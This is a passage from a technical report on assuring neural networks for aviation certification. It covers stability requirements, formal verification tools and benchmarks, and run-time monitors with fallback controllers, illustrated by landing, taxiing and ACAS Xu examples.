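When the viewpoint changes, the correct output changes too. If an aircraft moves 3 metres to the right, its estimated offset should change by 3 metres, and a network that ignored the movement would be stable but wrong. Engineers can describe changes in viewpoint or weather by physical parameters, such as metres of movement or fog density, and require the output to follow the movement to within δ or to stay accurate up to a stated density. Results for fog depend on how accurately the fog is modelled. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones and scatters light from the runway lights, and a filter that only whitens the image reproduces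 neither effect.

### Deriving ε and δ from a landing requirement

For sensor noise, pixel distance works better. Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's sideways offset during landing from a 128-by-128-pixel greyscale image, and the guidance may be wrong by at most 5 metres. Engineers reserve 2 metres for errors from camera alignment and the systems that use the estimate, and 2 metres for the network's error on noise-free images. The remaining 1 metre is δ, the allowance for the effect of noise.

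To choose ε, they measure the camera's noise. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255. Suppose noise shifts each pixel's brightness independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 level. An image has 16,384 pixels, so even shifts that are rare for a single pixel occur somewhere in it.

| ε | Chance that a given pixel exceeds it | Images with at least one such pixel |
|---|---|---|
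| 4 levels | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 2 in 3 |
| 5 levels | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1 in 100 |
| 6 levels | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1 in 31,000 |

With 770 images per approach, an ε of 5 would be too small for at least one image in almost every approach. An ε of 6 would be too small in about 1 approach in 40, usually for only one pixel in one image. The requirement could therefore be that, for every image in the ODD, changing each pixel by up to 6 levels moves the estimate by at most 1 metre.

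This requirement is much stricter than one about random noise because it covers the worst possible pattern, in which every pixel shifts by 6 levels in whichever direction does the most harm. Random noise practically never produces that pattern. An applicant could instead add random noise to test images and measure how often the estimate moves by more than a metre. That test is easier to pass, but it gives no protection against someone who designs a harmful pattern.

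Noise also changes over a camera's life. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, recommends that engineers consider ageing when they model noise for testing. If the standard deviation grew to 1.5 levels, the same reasoning would give an ε of 9.

### What the MLEAP experiments found

The MLEAP project looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives for learning assurance. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union. The French testing laboratory LNE worked on the completeness and representativeness of data, Airbus Protect on generalisation, and the software company Numalis on stability and robustness. The consortium's findings do not bind EASA.

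Slides that EASA (2024) published from a conference that July give targets and results for three aviation functions:

| Function | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | At most 10% of words wrong | Airbus's model did very well on Airbus recordings and poorly on public ones |
| Finding damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | 62% for dents and 41% for lightning strikes |
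| Replacing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables with 45 networks | 100% agreement with the tables | Good, but below 100% |

Much of this is due to the data. The damage detector had 3,659 training images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes. The test set had only three images of lightning strikes, so the figure for lightning is very uncertain. A newer type of network later reached about 95 per cent. The speech recordings came from a few French airports. No amount of added noise would reproduce the microphones and accents of other airports, so stability tests would not have revealed the weakness.

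LNE found more than 80 methods for assessing data and selected about 20 for testing, but none measured completeness or representativeness directly. The generalisation bounds were tight only for small networks with plenty of data.

The most detailed stability results concern a small network that decides whether a greyscale image from the Rosetta space mission shows a crater. Its accuracy was above 95 per cent. For each image, Numalis tried to prove that no disturbance of a given kind could change the network's answer.

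| Disturbance | Images with proved stability |
|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to 1 level | 92% |
| Every pixel, by up to 2 levels | 12% |
| A line of pixels, as from gamma radiation, by up to 255 levels | 50% |
| A halo from light in the lens, by up to 10 levels | 33% |

The first two rows show the better result from two proof methods. A missing proof may mean that the network fails or that the method is too coarse, and the consortium did not settle which. Still, if a landing network behaved similarly, a proof for an ε of 6 levels would be far out of reach. The third row is more encouraging, because many proofs succeeded even at full strength for a narrow disturbance that engineers can describe precisely.

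Stability checks also revealed a weakness that the overall accuracy did not show. Under the strongest radiation, proofs of stability succeeded for 68 per cent of images in one category and 25 per cent in the other. The consortium concluded that the network had not been trained adequately on one of the categories. In another experiment, on heart rhythms, several recordings with unstable classifications turned out to be mislabelled, so stability checks can also help engineers correct their training data.

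According to the report published by EASA, removing a single example from the heart-rhythm network's large training set and retraining it changed its test accuracy by around 10 per cent in either direction. One example seems unlikely to matter that much, so random differences between training runs may account for most of the change.

The robustness results are less precise. The damage detector's performance on dents dropped significantly when engineers blurred images or changed their brightness. For speech, the consortium decided that changing the speed of recordings was not enough and that realistic tests needed more outside data and human judgement. EASA concluded that formal methods can verify stability, within limits on network size, but it expected evaluations that rely on expert judgement to remain case by case.

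### What ISO/IEC 24029 and the space handbook add

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. As the report published by EASA describes it, the series defines four kinds of property:

- **Stability:** the output stays the same throughout a stated domain, which suits categories.
- **Sensitivity:** the output changes by no more than a stated amount, which suits numbers.
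- **Relevance:** the inputs that influence the output most are the ones experts expect, such as the wheels when a network recognises a vehicle.
- **Reachability:** a system that the network controls never enters a forbidden state, however many steps it takes.

A stability or sensitivity criterion must specify the domain it covers and what it requires there. This makes claims easier to compare than under EASA's guidance, which lets applicants choose the limits. The standards also call for engineers to recheck the properties on the hardware that will run the network.

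Reachability is closest to what matters for safety. Each output of a taxiing network steers the aircraft and so determines the next image. A 1-metre error that alternates between left and right may do no harm, while a smaller error that is always to the same side could take the aircraft off the pavement. A limit on the error for each image cannot distinguish the two. But proving a reachability property requires a model of how the aircraft's movement changes the images, which is hard to build for a camera.

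Galibert and colleagues disclose that Numalis edits the ISO/IEC series and also makes Saimple, the tool MLEAP used for many of its proofs. Numalis knows the subject well, but its two roles mean that MLEAP was not an independent test of the standard's approach.

The space handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, gives guidance rather than requirements and excludes the most critical category of software. It describes output bounds and stability under input changes, which it calls robustness, and extends the idea to whole control loops. It also briefly discusses unintended behaviour, which ECSS warns that requirements-based tests might not reveal. It suggests saliency analysis, detection of out-of-distribution inputs, a surrounding "safety cage", and avoiding transfer learning, which can leave functions from the original task in the network. The list omits stability, which seems a fair judgement of what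 stability can do about behaviour nobody thought of, though it undervalues stability as protection against noise.

### Stable networks can be wrong

Stability implies little about correctness, as the three taxiing networks trained on morning images show. Their outputs were x₁, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and x₂, where x₁ is the offset from the paint and x₂ is the offset from the shadow. For all three, changing each measurement by up to 0.1 metres changes the output by at most 0.1 metres. They therefore all have a Lipschitz constant of 1, in the afternoon as well as the morning. Any stability requirement of this form that accepts the good network also accepts the one that steers the wrong way.

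Evidence of stability has to come with evidence of accuracy, because a stable network can still be wrong. A network that always reports zero would be perfectly stable, and a detector can mistake a motorway for a runway and keep doing so when the image changes slightly. Even with both kinds of evidence, the network may be stable and accurate only near the images that engineers examined.

The gaps between those images are large. Shifting an image by one pixel changes some pixels by 150 levels, so a proof for changes of up to 6 levels would usually not extend to the next frame of the same approach. But for a network with few inputs, a global property can cover the gaps between tested inputs. Suppose engineers prove that a predicted braking distance never changes by more than 50 metres for each metre per second of speed. They test the network at 201 speeds, spaced 0.4 metres per second apart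 from 0 to 80, and find no error above 10 metres.

Every untested speed is within 0.2 of a tested one. Over that interval the prediction changes by at most 10 metres, and the true distance, v²/4, by at most 8. The error therefore never exceeds 10 + 10 + 8 = 28 metres, which is within the tolerance of 30. With 14 inputs, as in the helicopter weight estimator, an equally fine grid would need about 10³² tests.

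Local properties are more useful than an accuracy figure alone because they exclude one known kind of surprise. If a proof shows that noise cannot move an estimate by more than a metre, a test on one image also covers every noisy version of it. The requirement is clear enough for engineers to tell when a network fails it, and a failure often comes with an example they can study. However, local properties only cover surprises that somebody has already described, and the shadow and the motorway were troublesome because nobody had described them.

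### What stability costs in accuracy

A stability requirement can also be too strict. Suppose ε is 6 levels and a faint, distant runway light makes one pixel 10 levels brighter. A picture in which that pixel is only 5 levels brighter lies within ε of both the picture with the light and the picture without it. A detector that is stable at this middle picture must give the same answer for all three, so it cannot detect the light. Only a smaller ε or a better camera can remove this conflict, however well the detector is trained.

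Other drawbacks depend on the network's design. To make the damage detector easier to analyse, the MLEAP consortium replaced its activation function with a simpler one. Average precision, a common score for detectors, then fell from 67 to 15 per cent for one class of damage and rose from 52 to 80 per cent for another, according to the report published by EASA. These figures come from a small test set, but they suggest that a network modified for the sake of a proof needs to be fully evaluated again.

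Training in more varied conditions can involve a similar trade-off. In Paul and colleagues' runway project, the network trained in all four kinds of light performed slightly worse in the morning than the one trained only in morning light, but far better at night. That trade-off is clearly worthwhile for an aircraft that flies at night.

Improving stability does not always reduce accuracy. When the MLEAP consortium added slightly rotated copies to a set of clothing pictures, both accuracy and stability under small rotations improved, according to EASA's slides. Performance deteriorated once the copies outnumbered the originals. An applicant therefore has to measure accuracy again after each attempt to improve stability, and has good reason to set ε no higher than the measured noise requires.

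## What can formal analysis prove about a network?

Formal analysis means reasoning mathematically about a network's calculations, so that a single result covers every input in a stated region, including untested ones. When the MLEAP team failed to prove that its crater detector was stable, it could not tell whether the problem lay in the network or the proof method. An applicant needs to know which one to improve, and some methods of formal analysis make it possible to find out.

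The engineer supplies a region of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet there. A program then looks for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. If the program shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the network meets the condition throughout the region.

Tests can find counterexamples too, but passing them does not guarantee how the network behaves on untested inputs. Suppose a network's first input ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the network misbehaves only when that input falls in a band one-billionth wide. A random test has a 1 in 200 million chance of hitting the band, so a million tests would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it. A proof covers the whole region, so it cannot miss the band.

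### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative numbers into zero. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.3.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest value each step could produce:

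1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. So does x₂ − x₁.
2. After ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. Their sum y lies between 0 and 0.4.

This does not prove that y stays below 0.3, but it does not show a violation either. The method adds the highest value of h₁ to the highest value of h₂, although the two nodes can never be positive at the same time.

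Splitting the problem into two cases recovers that information. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. If x₂ is larger, the same argument applies with the inputs swapped. The two cases cover the whole region, so y never exceeds 0.2 and the network meets the requirement.

Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, which means it never proves a false property but may fail to prove a true one. A method that keeps splitting until every node is definitely on or off is also complete, so with enough time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. If the requirement were that y stays below 0.1, splitting would find the counterexample x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4. Engineers could check it by running the network on that input, which gives an output of 0.2.

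The drawback is the amount of computation, because each node that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. With 300 such nodes, there are up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Analysing a smaller region can reduce this number. For example, if x₁ stays above 0.55 and x₂ below 0.45, the first node is always on and the second is always off, so there is only one case to check.

Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. When the input z of a node ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, its output never exceeds the line 0.5z + 0.1. Since z is x₁ − x₂ for h₁ and x₂ − x₁ for h₂, adding the two lines cancels the z terms and gives y ≤ 0.2 without any split. At z = 0, however, the line gives an upper bound of 0.1 when the true output is 0. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer until the program has to split anyway.

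### Collision avoidance in 45 small networks

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Christensen and colleagues point out that a recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. For an early prototype, researchers replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

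The networks became the standard test for formal analysis after *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of them. Each network has 300 hidden nodes and receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

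Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each node by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows values that violate the node's activation function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a node into its on and off cases only after correcting it five times. Often, it needed to split only about 10 per cent of the nodes.

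| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
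| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in a given region, such as "strong right" for a nearby aircraft approaching from the left | 1 for each | All proved | 89 hours |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | not given |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

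In total, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault, because the network's advice for that input was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to remove it by retraining.

The team decided that the behaviour in the 35 counterexamples to property 2, by contrast, was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may keep advising it even when the other aircraft is far away. The property had been too strict, which nobody knew until the program checked the networks against it. For unspecified behaviour, this result is valuable in itself because it forced engineers to decide whether they wanted something the networks were already doing.

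Katz and colleagues also tested stability around five arbitrary input points. For one point, a proof took 6 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01, on the scale the network uses, and about four hours when it could change by up to 0.1. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast for every network is unlikely to exist.

### What current tools can handle

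These run times are out of date. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including property 7, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139, which shows how much splitting contributes.

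The table gives the best tool's results on some of the other networks. Parameters are weights and biases.

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft bearing | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Distance to a vehicle in computer-generated camera images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
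| Sorting small photographs into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Network size clearly matters less than it used to, but how many inputs can vary, and by how much, still matters a great deal. The photograph questions are also harder than average, because the benchmark's organisers removed those that a simple method could prove.

For a landing camera, the most relevant figures come from photograph classifiers that Kaulen trained to be easy to prove stable. When each pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 66.0 per cent both correct and stable. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design classified 57.2 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 35.5 per cent both correct and stable. In the landing example, a proof would have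 to cover changes of up to 6 levels to allow for camera noise.

The tool ran out of time on only 1.3 per cent of the images at 8 levels. For about 20 per cent of the images, therefore, the network's answer was correct but the tool found a small change that made it wrong. A faster tool would not help with these, because the fault is in the network. A landing network might do better, because a runway seen from a known angle is an easier subject than ten kinds of animal and vehicle. But its images would be larger, with 16,384 pixels in the earlier example compared with 1,024 here.

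### ForMuLA and the life of a bearing

Aerospace companies have tried these methods on their own networks. In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied a tool called Venus to two systems from Boeing. Venus either established conditions in which the systems could operate safely or produced counterexamples.

The study with the closest link to certification is ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), which EASA and Collins Aerospace published in April 2023. Its example was a network that uses sensor readings to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a mistake is less urgent than it would be in flight.

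According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* page, formal methods can help meet objectives in the agency's guidance for stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. Issue 02 of the guidance covers these in LM-12, LM-13 and LM-10 respectively. The study also checked data quality, but used statistical methods because a proof about a network cannot show whether its training data were representative.

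Collins Aerospace turned the example into a public benchmark with three kinds of property:

- For stability, between 2 and 16 readings change by 5 to 40 per cent, and the estimate must stay within limits.
- For monotonicity, readings shift in one direction by 5 to 20 per cent, and the estimate must respond in the expected direction.
- For "if-then" properties, readings lie in given ranges, and the estimate must lie in a matching range.

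Monotonicity is especially useful here because it expresses engineering knowledge that the network may not have learned from its training data. For example, the network should not predict a longer remaining life for a bearing that shows more wear.

EASA concluded that the work gave concrete evidence that formal methods can support verification, but that the tools needed to be able to handle larger networks. For this example, they now can. In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 questions about the bearing networks, finding that 45 properties held and 17 did not. The benchmark deliberately includes large disturbances, so the failures do not show that the product is faulty.

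A harder problem is that the proofs may cover only part of the input space. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), Kirov, Rollini and colleagues wanted to prove properties for all inputs to a prognostics network. To make this practical, they proved them only in the neighbourhood of each point in the test dataset, and left the detailed justification for this step to future work. Each proof covers infinitely many inputs, but none covers the inputs between neighbourhoods. For example, if the test data include no overheated bearings, the network's behaviour on them remains unproven.

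### How DO-333 gives credit for a proof

Applicants for aviation certification can already use proofs about conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, allows them to meet some verification objectives by formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. They must state the property they want to prove in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that the method is sound, and justify every assumption.

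A method can be used to claim credit under DO-333 only if it never declares a false property true. Incomplete methods such as interval arithmetic can qualify, even though they sometimes fail to prove a true property. SobolBox, one of the tools in the competition, is useful for finding faults but does not qualify, because it estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and may report that a property holds without having proved it.

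Formal methods eliminate "some, but not all" testing, according to slides from Collins Aerospace (2019). Engineers still have to run the software on the aircraft's computer, because a proof assumes that the hardware matches its description.

The landing gear warning shows how effective a proof can be for ordinary code. A program that tries to prove the requirement for every possible input must include the maintenance flag, and it soon returns a counterexample with the aircraft at 900 feet, the gear up and the flag set. This reveals the flag even if nobody has measured coverage or suspected that the flag exists.

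When proofs replace tests of the code, there are no test runs from which to measure structural coverage. DO-333 therefore calls for other evidence, including that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains nothing extraneous. An applicant can provide this evidence for the landing gear warning, where a single rule gives the right answer for every input. For a runway detector, nobody can show that the requirements are complete. A proof of stability can still earn credit for stability, but it cannot replace structural coverage as a way to expose unintended behaviour.

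### Someone has to write the property

For a network that copies a table, engineers can take the property to be proved from the table. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier project that divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes. For each box, the researchers tried to prove that all the advice the network could give there was consistent with the table. They ran a fast, incomplete method first, then used complete solvers on the boxes it left undecided. This comes close to proving that the network has no unintended behaviour in that part of the space, including at inputs between the table's entries. Where a proof failed, the system used the table instead of the network.

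Even perfect agreement would not show that two aircraft avoid each other, because that depends on how they move after each piece of advice. For simplified systems, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combines analysis of the networks with a model of the aircraft's motion, so the proof follows an encounter step by step.

Attempting a proof can also reveal behaviour that nobody anticipated, as long as the inputs that cause it lie inside the region. Suppose engineers could give the three taxiing networks the offset from the paint and the offset from the shadow as separate inputs. They require a positive output whenever the paint is 1 to 3 metres away on one side, and allow the shadow to be anywhere within 3 metres on either side. The good network passes, but the one that averages the two offsets fails, because a paint offset of 1 and a shadow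 offset of −3 give an output of −1. The analysis finds this failure even if the engineers never considered where shadows fall in the afternoon.

A real taxiing network receives pixels, though, and has no input for the position of a shadow. One benchmark in the competition addresses this by joining two networks. The first generates taxiway images from the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene, and the second steers from those images. The combined network has only four inputs, so a proof can cover a whole range of positions and scenes, but only scenes that the first network can generate. If the first network learned from morning images, every shadow edge it generates may lie along the paint, and a steering network that follows shadows would pass.

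Another approach is to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves. A benchmark for indoor robots does this for movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft on approach moves about 7 metres between images, or 700,000 times as far. The comparison exaggerates the difference because indoor scenes are much closer to the camera, but a proof that covers a whole landing is still a long way off.

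### From exact numbers to the aircraft's processor

Most proof methods treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding 1 gives 1. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but two processors that add the same products in different orders can still give slightly different outputs.

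Quantisation, storing weights with fewer digits to save memory, causes larger changes. The simple runway detector reports a runway when its score, 0.46x₁ − 0.44x₂, is positive. If x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 1.05, the score is at most 0.46 − 0.462 = −0.002, which proves that the detector never reports a runway in this region. Rounding the weights to one decimal place changes the score to 0.5x₁ − 0.4x₂, which is 0.08 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.05. The installed detector therefore reports a runway there, even though the proof about the original was correct.

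Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stronger property. Rounding adds 0.04x₁ + 0.04x₂ to the score. If x₂ is at most 1.1, the increase is at most 0.084, so proving that the original score stays below −0.084 also proves that the rounded version's score stays below 0. They can instead analyse the version installed on the aircraft. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new format for stating properties, allows a property to refer to more than one network. Engineers need this to prove that a converted network stays close to the original.

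The proof tool also rounds its calculations. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions were too slow, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. One current tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition's organisers have a rule for borderline cases. If a counterexample breaks a property only when they allow an error of 0.0001 in the output, the tool that found it receives full points, but another tool's proof of the same property also stands. That is fair in a contest, but an applicant would have to find out which result is right for the aircraft's own processor.

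Finally, tools contain mistakes. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions and had one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second and had none. In aviation, an applicant would have to show that a tool is reliable before its results could be accepted unchecked. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proofs. A separate, much simpler program could then check every step, so the applicant would no longer have to trust the tool that found the proof.

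## Can monitoring and a fallback contain what was never specified?

A proof covers only the properties someone has stated. Another strategy is to accept that the network may do something nobody foresaw and to limit any resulting harm. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the system while it operates and, if something looks wrong, switches to a fallback such as a simpler controller, the brakes or the pilot. This can directly support a claim of innocuity, because some monitors can respond to a dangerous effect whatever caused it.

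### A trusted system around an untrusted function

The idea comes from control engineering. In the simplex architecture, which researchers proposed in 1998, a simple and thoroughly verified controller protects a system from a better-performing one that nobody can fully verify. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269-17, which applies the idea to unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe a revision with these parts:

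| Part | Role | Example for a taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the task, without full assurance | A network that locates the centreline |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use them | A comparison of GPS with other sensors |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour | A check on the distance from the centreline |
| Switch | Passes on the output that the monitor selects | A change from steering to braking |
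| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Braking to a stop |

Every part except the complex function must have the assurance level the task requires. If taxiing required level A, the monitor, the switch and the brakes would need level A, while the network could be supported by little evidence of its own. One aim of the revision is to let applicants improve the network later with few changes to the certification.

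The applicant must also check that each condition in which the network will operate has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the applicant must develop it or prohibit operation in that condition.

EASA does not recognise ASTM F3269-17 as an acceptable means of compliance. Cima and colleagues want the network, its tracking software and its input monitor to share a high assurance level, and they would not lower it because an outer safety monitor is present. They accept that the ASTM architecture can be valid where it is feasible, but not that it can generally replace guarantees about the network. If a network always failed, a perfect monitor would detect every failure, but the aircraft would still lack the function the network was meant to provide.

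### Monitoring the input

An input monitor is meant to reject unsuitable data before the network uses them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests two kinds on the runway detection task. One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits in the ODD. Engineers can verify such rules in the ordinary way, but the rules cover only what the aircraft can measure. In this experiment, the rules left out weather because the dataset did not record it.

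The other kind of monitor looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the data the network trained on. The researchers calculate four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. For each property, they find the range that contains nearly all the training images. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its range.

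If each range leaves out 1 per cent of ordinary images, the four checks together reject between 1 and 4 per cent of them. Over an approach of 770 images, they would reject 8 to 31 on average. The checks also test each property separately, so they miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. In the taxiing example, the afternoon shadow could lie in a new place without making the image unusually bright or dark.

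More elaborate monitors exist because images contain so much information. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, which any monitor has to summarise. Cima and colleagues point out that unusual data can still produce an ordinary summary, although an unusual summary does mean that the data are unusual. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, can produce a richer summary. If the rebuilt image is poor, the original was probably unfamiliar. But an autoencoder is itself a trained network, and its behaviour is as hard to trace to requirements as that of the network it monitors.

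One example is a system from Daedalean that uses a camera to look for other aircraft. The proposed monitor would check brightness and contrast in separate parts of the image as well as overall. If the sun saturates one of 100 regions at a brightness of 255 and the others average 100, the whole image averages 101.55, which looks normal, but an aircraft in the saturated region would be invisible. Correcting the brightness afterwards would not help, because the information is already lost.

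They also want applicants to estimate how often out-of-distribution data will get past the monitor. This is sensible, but the estimate requires examples of unfamiliar data, and nobody has collected the least familiar examples.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors and raise some false alarms, because networks fail on some familiar images and handle some unfamiliar ones correctly. During a Daedalean demonstration, a network identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a triangular mast, which resembles a cone. A monitor of brightness and contrast would not be expected to reject a clear picture of a traffic cone.

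### Monitoring the output

Other monitors check for signs of an error after the network has processed the image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* includes one that examines values near the end of the network. During development, the researchers record these values for every correct detection, sort them into groups, and note the range of each value within each group. In operation, the monitor accepts a detection only if its values all fall within the ranges of one group. This check might reject a motorway that the network has confidently identified as a runway. It can't catch a runway that the network misses altogether, because there is no detection to check.

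The experiment used 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 runways absent from the training data. The researchers also made 15 altered versions of each image, with fog, blur, noise or changed brightness at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not detect these alterations because the recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, which is a good reason to combine monitors. The training data are another reason for caution, since only 7,868 (64 per cent) of the 12,212 images made for this task met the ODD's limits on position and attitude.

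Many networks also output a confidence value, and a monitor could reject results with low confidence. This works only if the values are calibrated, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of answers given with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Cima and colleagues warn that modern networks are often poorly calibrated, although developers can partly correct this after training. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies this approach to landing, using a network that estimates the uncertainty of its own output. A network that is well calibrated on familiar images may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones, so a confidence monitor still needs an input monitor in front of it.

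A monitor can also compare successive outputs. An approaching aircraft moves about 7 metres between two images, so a position estimate that jumps by 50 metres must be wrong. Tracking software uses this by combining each new output with a prediction from the previous ones. This works well if errors are independent and average zero. Averaging 20 independent estimates with a typical error of 10 metres reduces the error to 10/√20, or about 2.2 metres. But if all 20 estimates are 10 metres too far right, averaging leaves the error at 10 metres.

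Cima and colleagues expect both isolated and persistent errors in traffic detection. An isolated error may depend on an accidental arrangement of pixels and disappear in the next image. Persistent errors may arise when the aircraft is in conditions that the training data covered poorly, and they continue as long as those conditions do. Cima and colleagues therefore ask for separate measurements for different operating conditions. Tracking removes many isolated errors, but unspecified behaviour such as following a shadow is persistent.

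### The taxiing demonstration

Monitors of the system's state check whether the aircraft is still safe, regardless of how the network reached its answer. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded the best-known aviation example, which dates from 2020, and Boeing provided a simulator and a small test aircraft.

The network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images to guide the steering. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a very similar network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. It received colour images of 360 by 200 pixels from a camera on the wing and used each one to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A conventional controller turned these estimates into steering commands.

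According to Cofer's slides, three monitors estimated the same distance without the network:

- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's velocity over time. It was the preferred source.
- The vision monitor used conventional edge and pattern detection to find the painted line. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrected the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor added up measured acceleration. It was the last resort, because its errors grow quickly. With a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the estimate would be 2 metres out after 20 seconds and 18 metres out after a minute.

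A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. The system then commanded normal speed, slow speed or a halt, depending on where the aircraft was and where it would come to rest if it braked. Slowing down gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates and avoided unnecessary stops on the runway. The team used formal specifications to generate the selector and the software that issued these commands, with proofs of correctness. A separate monitor checked whether images resembled the training data, but the team did not trust it to keep the aircraft safe and used it only to help decide when normal taxiing could resume.

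The command to slow down matters because braking takes time. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, the monitor's estimate may be off by 1 metre, and the aircraft is heading 6° away from the line. The aircraft takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Sideways movement while stopping | Offset at which braking must start |
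|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 35 m | 3.7 m | 3.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 11.25 m | 1.2 m | 5.8 m |

At the lower speed, the network has much more room to make and correct mistakes before the monitor has to stop the aircraft.

The team provoked failures by using the network trained only on morning images, and another trained only on afternoon images, which taxied the aircraft at noon. In both cases, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) adds that a live aircraft stopped when its camera image was noisy or obscured, and steered around an obstacle.

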